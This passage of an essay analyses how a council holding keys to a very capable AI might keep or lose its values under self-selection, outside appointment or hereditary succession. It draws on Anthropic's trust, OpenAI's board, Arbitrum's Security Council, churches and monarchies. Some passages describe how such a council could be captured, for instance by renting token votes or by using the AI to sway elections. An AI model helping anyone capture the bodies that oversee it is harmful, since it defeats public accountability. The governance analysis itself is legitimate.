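Like the unfilled council described at the beginning, Founder LLC could shrink to one person with full command, but only for a limited time. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, and at the end of it the company cancels the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about a year and a half, and until it ends a sole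 remaining founder could presumably direct the share alone.

The newsletter thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to KSL, the directors would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only about a third of the board in any year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers.

This delay makes the succession rule more important than the trust's present power would suggest. If the founders stay for another twenty years, the trustees will have held twenty annual elections by then, and Anthropic, under the founders' leadership, could have commented on every newcomer. The trustees who take over would have been elected while the founders were still in charge. They might be excellent, but the founders' opinions of them would probably have had more influence than any outsider's, and most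 of their experience as trustees would be of working alongside managers they could not easily overrule.

### Who can abolish the trust

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and says it is rare to get such a thing right the first time. It therefore made the trust possible to change. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers that includes one of the trust's designers, lists three ways of amending it:

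- the trustees and the stockholders agree;
- the trustees and the directors agree, which is possible only until the trust gains the power to elect most of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

Critics have focused on the third. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The post adds that the company can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Anthropic replies, in effect, that nobody should make an untested institution permanent. The required supermajority also rises as the trust gains power, which makes the trust harder to abolish.

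loops found no clause in the company's pre-listing charter that let stockholders override the trust, and turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. But the trust agreement determines who the trustees are and what they may do. If a supermajority can rewrite that agreement, it can replace the people who vote the share without changing the share itself. loops therefore suspects that any power to dismantle the trust is in the agreement.

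The listing seems to have given this power mainly to people inside the company. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Needing the employees' support makes it harder to overrule the trust than if the founders could do so alone. Employees who have pledged a lot of stock may care a great deal about the mission, and some would probably resist an attempt to abolish the trust for profit. But they also work for the founders, and many probably joined because they admired them.

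Suppose the trustees believe the company is about to release a dangerous model. They tell their appointees on the board to stop the release, and prepare to replace any who refuse. The founders and most employees think the trustees are wrong. If those two groups can overrule the trust, the trustees will lose, however carefully they have chosen their fellow trustees. They know this in advance, so they may never try to stop the release.

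The same knowledge can affect whom they elect. A trustee who expects a confrontational colleague to provoke a vote against the trust has a respectable reason to prefer someone more agreeable, since she may sincerely believe that a cautious trust is better than none. If enough trustees reason this way for enough years, the trust will consist of people the founders and employees don't want to remove. Every election will have followed the rules, and the voting record would show no outside interference.

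A council over an AI has the same problem. Suppose the council's five seats can be filled only with the agreement of all the remaining members, but the company's owners can abolish the council by a simple majority and issue new keys. The unanimity rule then protects the members from one another but not from the owners, who have the final say over the AI whenever they choose to use it. A founder who wants the succession rule to matter has to make abolishing the council at least as hard as capturing its seats.

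Removing every route to abolition would be dangerous in a different way, because nobody could then get rid of a council that had gone bad. One compromise would be to require two votes several years apart, so that people could not abolish the council just to win a current dispute.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that even if someone not bound by the company's mission came to hold the share, directors would still have to follow provisions about the company's public purpose. But directors have wide discretion in balancing that purpose against profit, and Anthropic created the trust because it doubted that this legal duty would be enough by itself.

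### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it later set up a company to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control of that company. The board chose its own members, and no investor could vote them out. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. They had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have ever had, since they could dismiss the chief executive themselves.

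Three of the nine directors on OpenAI's board left during 2023, and the remaining six had not replaced them by November. Four of the six then dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him. Four votes would not have been a majority of nine, so the dismissal may have been possible only because the seats were empty, although nobody can know how three other directors would have voted.

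Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and the company's staff. Many employees held valuable shares, as Time points out, and the company's value seemed likely to collapse. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The directors had an undisputed legal right to keep Altman out, but using it might have left the company with almost no staff.

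Altman got his job back. By Time's count, three directors had dismissed him, and two of them resigned. A fourth, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had also voted for the dismissal before changing sides, and he lost his seat too. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. The outgoing directors negotiated their successors with Altman and settled on Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman did not immediately return to the board, and the new directors commissioned an outside investigation of the dismissal. In March 2024, the new board added three more members and gave Altman back his seat.

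The board never lost its legal power to choose its own members, but the departing directors chose their successors under threat, and from people whom the man they had just dismissed would accept. Although this was formally co-optation, it was close to outside appointment by whoever could credibly threaten to ruin the company.

The result may reflect a loss of independence. Time describes the new board as better suited to a fast-growing business than to a research laboratory worried about powerful AI. But the staff may also have been right to want Altman back. The directors explained their decision poorly, and the staff weren't necessarily acting to protect their shares. The episode shows that people outside the board could change it within a week, but not whether the change was a correction or drift, because they could have forced it in either case.

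Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen there. He told them it could not. In one sense he was right, because the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive overnight. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. If directors elected by the trust dismissed a popular founder, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

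OpenAI's board gave way to the threat of a mass resignation because the company needed its engineers. A council that controls a very capable AI might not face that threat. If the AI did most of the engineers' work, a mass resignation would do much less damage, and the council could wait for the protest to end. That would make a good council safer from investors and a popular chief executive, but it would also free a bad council from one of the few checks that have reversed a decision by a self-perpetuating board at an AI company.

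### OpenAI's rule since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time, and its own board continued to choose its members. The formal structure is therefore like Anthropic's, with a self-perpetuating body above the company's board. The foundation's power went further than the trust's, since it covered every seat on the company's board and did not depend on a committee of founders.

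The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it therefore has a financial reason to want high profits, although it would have to spend the money on its charitable purpose.

But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. When the same people serve on both, they are unlikely to remove themselves for failing to oversee the chief executive properly, and anyone they choose for one board will probably end up on the other. Altman sat on both boards and helped choose the foundation's directors while running the business they were meant to control. Cuéllar, by contrast, gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust when he went to work for the company.

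## Outside appointment: drift follows the appointing authority

When somebody outside the council fills its seats, a bloc of three members can no longer bring in an ally, and a lone member can no longer keep a seat empty to protect his veto. The council's future depends on the appointing authority. If that authority's views change, or someone else takes control of it, the council will probably change too.

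One person, such as a country's president, may appoint every member of the council. Or five bodies may appoint one member each, for example a court, a legislature, a medical academy, a university and a patients' association. A charter can also give seats to whoever holds certain offices, such as chief justice or head of the central bank, for as long as they hold them. The council then gets members whom another institution chose for other reasons. Or an outside constituency may elect the members, as citizens elect a parliament.

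A drug company like Ben's would have to gain control differently under each arrangement. With one appointer, it has to win over one person. With five appointers, it has to win over at least four to get the four keys that direct the AI. With a constituency, it needs enough votes, and how many that takes depends on turnout.

### A delayed copy of the appointer

Suppose each new member shares the views of whoever appointed her and never changes her mind. With five seats and staggered ten-year terms, the council always consists of the last five appointees. Its average opinion is therefore the average of its appointers' opinions over the past ten years.

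Suppose the presidency alternates every eight years between a party that wants 20 per cent of the AI's work to go to mental illness and a party that wants 60 per cent. Each party makes four appointments before it loses office, so the council's average swings between 28 and 52 per cent. With twenty-year terms, each party makes only two, and the average swings between 36 and 44 per cent.

Long terms smooth out swings like these, but they only delay a lasting change. If the presidency passes for good to people who want 80 per cent, every member will also want 80 per cent after one full term, whether that takes ten years or twenty. An outside appointer faces no limit like the unanimity rule in the earlier example of elections by the remaining members, which kept every newcomer at 60 per cent or below, however extreme the candidates.

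Appointees don't always keep their appointers' views. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, put David Souter on the US Supreme Court in 1990, and Souter came to vote mostly with the liberal justices. Knowt's *Notes on A Case for Supreme Court Term Limits?*, a set of study notes, summarises a 2013 article in which Sharma and Glennon found that justices generally moved away from the appointing president's ideology with each term they served, and that the drift became significant at around the eleventh term. The Court's terms last a year, so a council member with a ten-year seat would leave at about the point where a justice's drift becomes significant. If the finding carries over to councils, short terms tie a council to its appointer in two ways, because the appointer replaces members sooner and the members have less time to develop views of their own.

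### How long a takeover takes

On a five-seat council with evenly staggered ten-year terms, a seat opens every two years. A new appointer who takes office just after a seat has been filled gains a majority in six years, by filling the seats that open in years two, four and six. One who takes office just before a seat opens gains a majority in four years. In either case, the appointer needs one more seat to command the AI.

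| Length of term | Time between vacancies | Years until a new appointer has filled three seats | Years until a new appointer has filled four seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| 10 years | 2 years | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 |
| 20 years | 4 years | 8 to 12 | 12 to 16 |

Founders can use the same arithmetic to work back from the number of seats a president may fill to the length of a term. If no president may serve longer than eight years, terms must be longer than 13 years and four months to guarantee that he fills no more than three seats, and longer than 20 years to guarantee no more than two. Longer terms equally slow a good president trying to replace a bad one's appointees.

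Staggered terms also take luck out of how many seats a president fills. If members instead served for life, stayed ten years on average and were equally likely to leave at any time, a president with a single four-year term would have about a 20 per cent chance of filling at least three of the five seats, and about a 14 per cent chance of filling none. With staggered ten-year terms, he would fill exactly two. To keep the schedule, the replacement for a member who dies early should serve only the rest of that member's term. If replacements got a full ten years, the appointer would gain from persuading friendly members to resign just before he left office.

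None of these delays works if the appointer can dismiss members, because a new appointer could then replace the whole council on his first day. Renewable terms create a milder version of the same problem, because members who hope to be reappointed have a reason to please him even if he didn't appoint them.

An appointer can also stop a council from acting by leaving seats empty. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 because nobody had filled its seats. On the five-key council, a president who disliked what the AI was doing could wait for two vacancies and leave them unfilled, without having to find loyal people to appoint. Nobody could then give the AI new orders.

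### Several appointers

If five separate bodies fill one seat each, a party that takes over one body gains only one key. But this protection depends on how independent the bodies are of one another. If a party has an even chance of controlling each body, and those chances are independent, it controls at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time. If a single election decides who controls three of the five, the figure rises to about 38 per cent. If the same election decides all five, it is 50 per cent, the same as with a single appointer.

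Members of a council with several appointers may also come to act as delegates. The patients' association will expect its member to speak for patients, and the legislature will expect its member to be loyal to it. Each member's values can then drift with those of her appointer, even while the council as a whole looks balanced. In Forethought's nine-country AI project, the key-holders are explicitly meant to represent their countries.

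### The Southern Baptist seminaries

In the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, a determined group set out to capture the appointing authority. The denomination's churches send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting that elects a president for a one-year term. The president has few direct powers, but he appoints a Committee on Committees. That committee nominates a second committee, which nominates the trustees of the denomination's six seminaries and its other agencies. The messengers vote on the nominations and usually accept them.

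In the late 1970s Paige Patterson, who ran a Bible college in Dallas, and Paul Pressler, a Texas judge, believed the seminaries employed professors who doubted that the Bible was free of error. They saw that a group could replace every trustee by winning the presidency often enough. This would take about ten years, because trustees served staggered terms and each president's choices took about two years to pass through the committees.

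Their candidate, Adrian Rogers, won in June 1979, and conservatives won every presidential election of the following decade. Some won narrowly, as Jerry Vines did in 1988 with less than 51 per cent of the vote. But the winning side chose the committee each time, so a bare majority of messengers was enough to fill nearly all the vacancies on every board. If the trustees had reflected the vote, moderates would have kept almost half the seats.

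Southeastern Seminary in North Carolina changed first. Its board had a conservative majority by 1987, and its president, Randall Lolley, resigned that autumn. Southern Seminary in Kentucky, the oldest of the six, got a conservative president, Albert Mohler, in 1993. The trustees of Southwestern Seminary in Texas dismissed their president, Russell Dilday, in March 1994. The conservatives thus took about eight years to win a majority on the first board and 15 to remake all three schools, roughly as one would expect with staggered terms and a slow chain of committees.

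Many professors left or lost their jobs. In 1995 Mohler removed Diana Garland as dean of Southern's school of social work after she publicly objected to his refusal to hire a professor who accepted women as pastors. In 2000 the Convention added to its statement of faith that only men may be pastors, and its seminaries teach accordingly.

### Baylor's escape

Baylor University in Waco had a different appointing authority, the Baptist General Convention of Texas, a state body with its own elections. Herbert Reynolds, the university's president, feared that conservatives would win control in Texas as they had nationally. In September 1990 the trustees amended the charter to replace themselves with a board of regents that would mostly choose its own members. The state convention disputed their right to do so, and under a 1991 settlement the regents chose three-quarters of the board and the convention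 one-quarter.

Baylor's trustees took power away from the body that had appointed them all. They could do this because they controlled the charter. An outside appointer can therefore lose its authority abruptly if its appointees are allowed to rewrite the succession rule. They are most likely to do so when they expect the appointer to send them colleagues they dislike.

In 1994 Baylor opened a seminary that trains women as well as men to be pastors. Garland moved to the university and became the first dean of its school of social work. Baylor has stayed Baptist, but it first allowed dancing on campus in 1996, and in 2011 the regents opened a minority of their seats to Christians from other denominations. So self-selection did not stop Baylor from changing. In 2016, after an investigation found that the university had badly mishandled reports of sexual assault, the regents removed the president,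 and many alumni complained that the board was accountable to nobody.

The two sides disagree about which institutions stayed faithful. Conservatives call the change in the seminaries a resurgence. In their view, the professors had drifted away from the churches that paid their salaries, and the new trustees brought the schools back to what their founders believed. Southern Seminary's founders had required professors to sign a statement of doctrine in the 1850s. Conservatives also believe Baylor's trustees took for themselves a university that generations of Texas Baptists had built.

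Moderates call the same events a takeover. They believe the heart of the Baptist tradition is freedom of conscience, meaning that no central body should tell a believer how to read the Bible. By that standard, the seminaries abandoned the founding values and Baylor protected them. Each side can point to something the founders believed. Both say they corrected drift that the other side caused, and the succession rules cannot settle the question.

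The comparison supports the narrower claim that the seminaries' boards followed the denomination's presidency, while Baylor's board, once it chose most of its own members, did not. But Baylor is a university, not a seminary, and it never had the same appointing authority as the other schools. Moderates kept control of the Texas convention, which had appointed Baylor's trustees, and in 1998 many conservatives left to form their own convention. Baylor might therefore have had much the same trustees even if it had never changed its charter. The people who changed it already opposed the conservatives, so their views, as well as the new rule, explain what Baylor did next.

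### Fixed terms on the US Supreme Court

Supreme Court justices serve for life, so the number a president appoints depends heavily on luck and on when justices choose to retire. Jimmy Carter appointed none in his four years as president, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four.

In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* (2022), Chilton, Epps and colleagues simulated how the Court's make-up would change under the main proposals for fixed terms. They found that the Court had been extremely unbalanced ideologically for 60 per cent of the time since 1937, when President Franklin Roosevelt tried to add justices. Any of the major proposals would have cut that time by almost half, to roughly a third of the period, according to WashU's *Supreme Court term limits would greatly reduce imbalance on the court*.

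The best-known proposals for Supreme Court term limits give each of the nine justices an 18-year term, with an appointment every two years. A president who serves eight years then fills four of the nine seats, one short of a majority. On the five-member council with ten-year terms, a seat also opens every two years, so the same president would fill four of the five. If the pace of appointments stays the same, having more seats and proportionally longer terms reduces the share that any one appointer can fill.

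How a council introduces fixed terms affects how long the change takes. Chilton and colleagues found that the Court could complete the change in 16 years if presidents began appointing justices to fixed terms immediately, but that it would take 52 years on average if each new appointment had to wait until the sitting justices had left. A council whose founders hold their seats for life would face the same choice, and the founders would presumably prefer the slower transition.

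A more balanced council may not be a better guardian of its mandate. The simulations measure the spread of ideology on the Court, and a balanced council could still misread its purpose. The gain from fixed terms also depends on parties taking turns in office. Democrats held the presidency for 20 years, from 1933 to January 1953, and by the end Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman had appointed all nine justices. Appointing one justice every two years would have given the same result within 18 years.

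Forecasts of the Court's future depend on similar assumptions. The *MSC Simulator*, an online tool, simulates 1,000 futures in which presidents and Senate majorities change, justices die or retire, and new nominees vary in ideology. It uses American history from 1948 to 2021 to estimate how often political control changes. That record of competitive elections may be a poor guide for a council that controls a very capable AI, because whoever commands the AI might be able to use it to avoid losing elections.

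### The Arbitrum Security Council

A key-holding council elected from outside already exists, though it controls valuable software, not an AI. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through an organisation called the ArbitrumDAO, with one vote per token. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets up a Security Council of twelve members, each with a key. Any nine of them can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Routine changes also need nine members, but take effect only after a delay so that users who object can withdraw their money first.

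The Council used these powers in spring 2026 to freeze 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency) connected with an attack on another project, KelpDAO, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). An American court then blocked anyone from moving the frozen money while the victims pursued their claims. So an outside court could still constrain this council, unlike the imagined council over an AI.

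The twelve members sit in two groups of six. Until 2026, members served one-year terms, with one group up for election every six months. A July 2026 proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), described voters and candidates as tired of such frequent elections and suggested two-year terms with one election a year. The constitution now includes the annual schedule, and under the proposal's timetable the next election is in March 2027.

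Since an election fills six seats and command takes nine keys, no group can win command in a single election. Two elections are enough, and the reform increased the gap between elections from six months to a year. A group that wants only to block the Council needs four keys, which it could win in one election. The constitution therefore advises against electing more than three people connected with the same organisation, but only as best practice.

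### Who actually votes

Few token holders take part. In the election that ended in May 2026, the six winners received between 20.8 million and 25.2 million votes each, about 134 million in total, by BeInCrypto's figures. *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026), a notice to voters, put 0.2 per cent of the eligible tokens at about 9.8 million, which implies about 4.9 billion eligible tokens. The winners' votes therefore represent about 2.7 per cent of them. The five losing candidates must each have had fewer votes than the last winner, so turnout was below 4.9 per cent even if all five came close. (Votes lose weight if people cast them late, so slightly more tokens may have taken part than these figures suggest.)

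Many holders let a delegate vote for them, and a few delegates have collected much of the voting power. Curialab's *Quantifying Decentralization* found that the ten largest addresses controlled nearly half of it, up from about 30 per cent in early 2023. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one holder has everything), has been about 0.97 since 2024.

Other token-governed organisations show a similar pattern, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Arbitrum. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 of them, not including Arbitrum. They argue that rules meant to make voting safer or easier tend to concentrate voting power. In 32 of the 36 organisations that require holders to register before voting, holders had registered less than half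 of the eligible tokens. Delegation concentrates power further. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, point out that a popular website for choosing delegates, which Arbitrum has used, lists those with the most voting power first by default, which helps them attract more.

An outside constituency can drift even if nobody changes their opinions. The Security Council formally answers to everyone who holds ARB, but its members need the support of perhaps a few dozen large delegates. A change among those delegates could therefore matter more than a change of opinion among thousands of small holders.

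### The price of a seat

The lowest-placed winner in 2026 got in with 20.8 million votes, or 0.42 per cent of the eligible tokens. At the price BeInCrypto gave, about 12 cents, that many tokens were worth roughly $2.5 million. A buyer would push up the price and might provoke opponents into voting, so a secure seat would cost more. blockful, in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, estimated that it would take about 30 million tokens, then worth $8.5 million. Voting does not use up tokens, so whoever bought enough to win six seats could use them to win six more at the next election.

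Renting votes costs far less than buying the tokens. *DAO Discussion* describes how somebody paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in the April 2025 election of a different Arbitrum committee. The tokens were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15 per cent of their value. The 19.3 million votes were nearly as many as it took to win a Security Council seat a year later.

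blockful, a firm that studies the security of such organisations, tried this in a Security Council election in the autumn of 2025. It stood as a candidate, bought votes through the same service, LobbyFi, and announced what it had done. The firm said that it wanted to expose the weakness and would resign if it won. It lost. Entropy, another firm active in Arbitrum's governance, said that delegates with votes in reserve had acted to push blockful out of the top six, and accused it of creating the very danger it wanted to study.

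The outcome is somewhat reassuring, since large delegates noticed the purchase and responded. But this was much easier than usual because the buyer told everyone. A serious attacker would presumably spread its purchases secretly across several reputable candidates.

Large holders could also disable the Council by removing four of its twelve members, because the remaining eight could not act. Token holders can remove a member if votes in favour and abstentions together reach 10 per cent of the eligible tokens and at least five-sixths of the votes cast favour removal. blockful reported that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, held more than 800 million ARB, presumably for its customers. If a thief stole those tokens and managed to vote with them, opponents would need more than 160 million votes to save a member. The six winners of 2026 received fewer votes than that between them, although a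 threat this grave would surely bring out more voters.

So far, however, the Council's membership has been very stable. According to *March 2025 Security Council Elections* (2025), all six people and firms elected that spring had served before. Four of the six won again in 2026. Voters appear to favour proven experts, which is reasonable because members must check software before approving it. L2BEAT, a delegate, says in *Security Council Elections* that it looks for strong technical knowledge, a public reputation to lose and no connection to the company or foundation behind Arbitrum. Three years of elections are too few to show how the Council would fare if its largest delegates came to want something else.

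A related organisation, ENS, which provides names for Ethereum addresses, doesn't stagger its elections. katherine.eth, in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, proposed that token holders elect all eight members of its next council together, with any five able to act. One election could therefore change who controls the council. Messias and Ide found that, in data up to June 2025, one ENS delegate controlled more than half of all delegated voting power. If that were still true at an election and few people voted their own tokens, one delegate might be able to choose the whole council.

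### When the appointer owes its place to the council

Outside appointment protects a council from its own members only if the appointer is independent of the council. Sometimes the council or its head chooses the people who will later appoint the council's members, and the council then perpetuates itself indirectly.

In the papacy, for example, only the pope appoints cardinals. When he dies or resigns, the cardinals under 80 meet in a conclave and elect the next pope by a two-thirds majority. A pope who reigns for long enough therefore appoints most of the people who choose his successor.

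| Conclave | Cardinals who voted | Cardinals appointed by the previous pope | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, after Benedict XVI | 115 | 67 (58%) | 77 |
| 2025, after Francis | 133 | 108 (81%) | 89 |

By the time Francis died in April 2025, after twelve years as pope, he had appointed enough of the voting cardinals for them to elect his successor without any other votes. Benedict XVI had appointed 20 of the others and John Paul II the remaining five. On 8 May, on the fourth ballot, the conclave elected Robert Prevost, now Leo XIV, whom Francis had made a cardinal less than two years earlier.

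The previous conclave, in 2013, suggests that popes cannot keep the Church on their own course indefinitely. John Paul II and Benedict XVI, both doctrinal conservatives, had appointed all 115 cardinals who voted. Those cardinals elected Francis, whom John Paul II had made a cardinal in 2001, and Francis soon took a noticeably different line from both predecessors.

Three features of a conclave probably limit a pope's influence over the cardinals he appointed. He is usually dead when they vote, so he can't reward or punish them. They also vote in secret, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes, so a majority smaller than that must find someone other cardinals can accept. Without these features, an appointer would have much more influence. If a council's chair appointed a panel that met in public every five years to decide whether he kept his job, the panel would have strong reason to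 renew him.

Arbitrum's Security Council members also have some say in choosing their colleagues. In a discussion of the election's final round, also titled *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026), a sitting member, Griff, published his votes for new members and said he was happy with the people he would get to work with. This is not improper, because Council members may hold tokens and act as delegates like anyone else. Another member, who also votes on behalf of other token holders, abstained on the proposal for two-year terms to avoid a conflict of interest. A binding rule could require every member to abstain from votes on changes to their own terms and on the choice of their colleagues.

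The constitution also lets nine members remove a colleague and, by a further vote of nine, fill the seat until its next scheduled election. This gives the Council a limited power to choose its own members. This power is hard to abuse because a group with nine votes already controls the Council.

A council that controls an AI could make its appointer dependent on it, even without formal power over him. Suppose a president who fills all five seats has four loyal members in place by the end of his eight-year limit. If they use the AI to help him stay in office longer, by influencing an election or replacing officials who refuse to cooperate, he and the members owe their positions to each other. The term limit protects the council only if he cannot command the AI before his eight years end, which is another reason to give members long terms.

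Adding more appointers helps only if the council cannot influence them through its AI. A court, a legislature and a medical academy may have no legal ties to the council but still depend on its AI for legal research, security or medical advice. The members could then use that dependence to influence the bodies that choose their successors, even though the charter lists those bodies as independent.

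## Hereditary designation

A council does not need an appointing authority if each seat passes automatically to its holder's heir. Nobody has to nominate or vote, and everyone can know years in advance who will receive a member's key when that member dies.

How hereditary designation affects a council's values depends greatly on whether members can choose their heirs or must follow a fixed order of inheritance. Suppose Ben, a member who votes for whatever suits a drug company, has an elder daughter who despises the company and a younger son who works for it. If the eldest child always inherits, the company loses its vote when Ben dies. If Ben can choose, he will probably pick his son, and the company will keep the vote. A better member could use the same freedom to pass over a child who was dishonest or couldn't follow the technical briefings.

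### A successor everyone knows in advance

If the heir takes over the day after a member dies, a bloc of three on the five-key council cannot elect an ally to gain the fourth key it needs, and nobody can keep the seat empty to protect a veto. Outsiders cannot fill seats either, so a president would appoint no members in eight years in office.

The best evidence for this advantage comes from monarchies. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) describe a dilemma that any autocrat faces. If he has no clear successor, his nobles cannot count on the next ruler to reward their loyalty, so they start preparing for a fight before he dies. If he names a successor, that person gains from his early death. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who the heir is, and the heir is usually young enough to wait.

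Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
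| Election, mainly by nobles | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Seniority (the eldest brother inherits) | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in a reign, the risk of deposition was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was still 63 per cent lower after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and how long the state had existed. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to be deposed as monarchs succeeded by sons. This fits the idea that impatient heirs are dangerous, but deposition may also have made a king's son less likely to inherit.

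Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared reigns within the same state under different rules, and the risk of deposition was still about 66 per cent lower under primogeniture. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a state may have changed its rule just when its kings were growing stronger. They also counted a succession law only if it had produced at least one orderly succession whose heir survived his first year, so the figures leave out laws that failed immediately.

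In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Opalo (2020) quotes the abstract of another study, which examined 28 states after monarchs died naturally. Rivals do not choose the date of a natural death, so a war that follows one is more likely to be about the succession itself. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and such wars became much rarer when hereditary monarchy replaced elective monarchy.

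All of this evidence measures whether rulers kept their thrones, so a cruel king who reigned until he died naturally counts as a success. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a summary of a later book on the subject, notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were readier for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture at first made monarchs more likely to lose their thrones to foreign enemies, and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. A council that controls a very capable AI might not have that long to recover from the failures of its early heirs.

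### Gaps in a fixed order

Some heirs will be children when they inherit, and a guardian will have to hold the key for them. For some years, whoever chooses the guardian has the power to appoint a member. Other holders will die without an eligible heir. If each holder has a one in six chance of this, a council of five has about a 60 per cent chance of losing at least one family line each time all the seats change hands. A rule can extend the order of succession to siblings and cousins, but they are the relatives most likely to dispute it.

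Marriage can concentrate power under hereditary succession. Kokkonen and Sundell list 19 states that practised primogeniture throughout their existence. Nine lost their independence: Mallorca was conquered, and the other eight merged peacefully through dynastic unions, in which one ruler inherits more than one throne. On a hereditary council, the children of two members could marry, and a grandchild could then inherit two keys. Two such marriages could leave two people holding four keys. The rule therefore has to bar anyone from holding two seats and specify who gets the spare one.

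Free choice of heir avoids some of these gaps but brings back the autocrat's dilemma. Peter the Great made free choice the law in Russia. According to Kokkonen and Sundell, monarchs with this power often put off naming anyone or changed their minds, and confusion over who had the better claim helped bring about the Norman invasion of England in 1066. Their figures group elected and selected monarchs together, so there is no separate estimate of the danger. A council could make each member register an heir publicly, but then every heir would know what he stood to gain from the member's death. If the names were secret, relatives and colleagues would compete to influence the choice without knowing who had been named.

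### How much of a founder's view reaches the heirs

A known heir keeps the council running, but the founders also care how the heir uses the key. Children's political views tend to resemble their parents', though far from perfectly.

Suppose the correlation between a parent's view and a child's is 0.5, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means the parent's view predicts the child's exactly. Suppose also that heirs' opinions vary as much as their parents' did, and that nothing else links an heir to earlier holders of the seat. Each heir's view is then, on average, half as far from the typical opinion as the parent's was.

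Take a founder who wants 70 per cent of the AI's work to go to mental illness when the average person wants 30. Her child will on average want 50 per cent, her grandchild 40, and the heir five steps after her about 31. The share of her original distance from the average that remains is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If heirs kept their seats as long as monarchs did under primogeniture, five steps would take a little over a century. Political scientists generally find that parents pass on party loyalty more reliably than opinions on particular policies, so 0.5 may be too high here. At 0.3, only about a quarter of 1 per cent would remain after five steps.

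Individual heirs would also differ widely from these averages. With a correlation of 0.5, the opinions of the heirs of five founders who agreed exactly would be spread about 87 per cent as widely as those of five strangers. A council whose founders were chosen because they agreed could soon struggle to find four members who agree on any order to the AI.

The estimate already includes the effect of an ordinary upbringing, because the children in such studies mostly grew up with the parents whose views they resemble. Only an unusually thorough upbringing would raise it. If such an upbringing raised the correlation to 0.8, about a third of the founder's distance would remain after five steps, although some children of strict parents rebel.

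Grandparents could also slow the drift. Suppose each heir takes on 0.4 of the parent's distance from the average and 0.2 of the grandparent's. The correlation between parent and child is still 0.5, but about 13 per cent of the original distance remains after five steps.

Training in the founder's own writings takes each heir back to the original view instead of the parent's version of it. Suppose a course moves each heir a fifth of the way from the view he would otherwise hold towards the founder's. After five steps, 34 per cent remains, and the decline has almost stopped.

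| What links heirs to the founder | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only, correlation 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| Parent only, correlation 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| Parent and grandparent | 50% | 40% | 26% | 13% |
| Parent (0.5) and training | 60% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| Training only, for unrelated successors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

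Most of the lasting benefit in the fourth row comes from the training, which a council could give to anybody. Family resemblance adds only 14 percentage points after five steps.

If the heirs all attend the same school and spend their holidays together, the school and their friends may keep their views close to the founders', even where parents have little influence. But if opinion at the school changes, the views of all five heirs will probably change with it.

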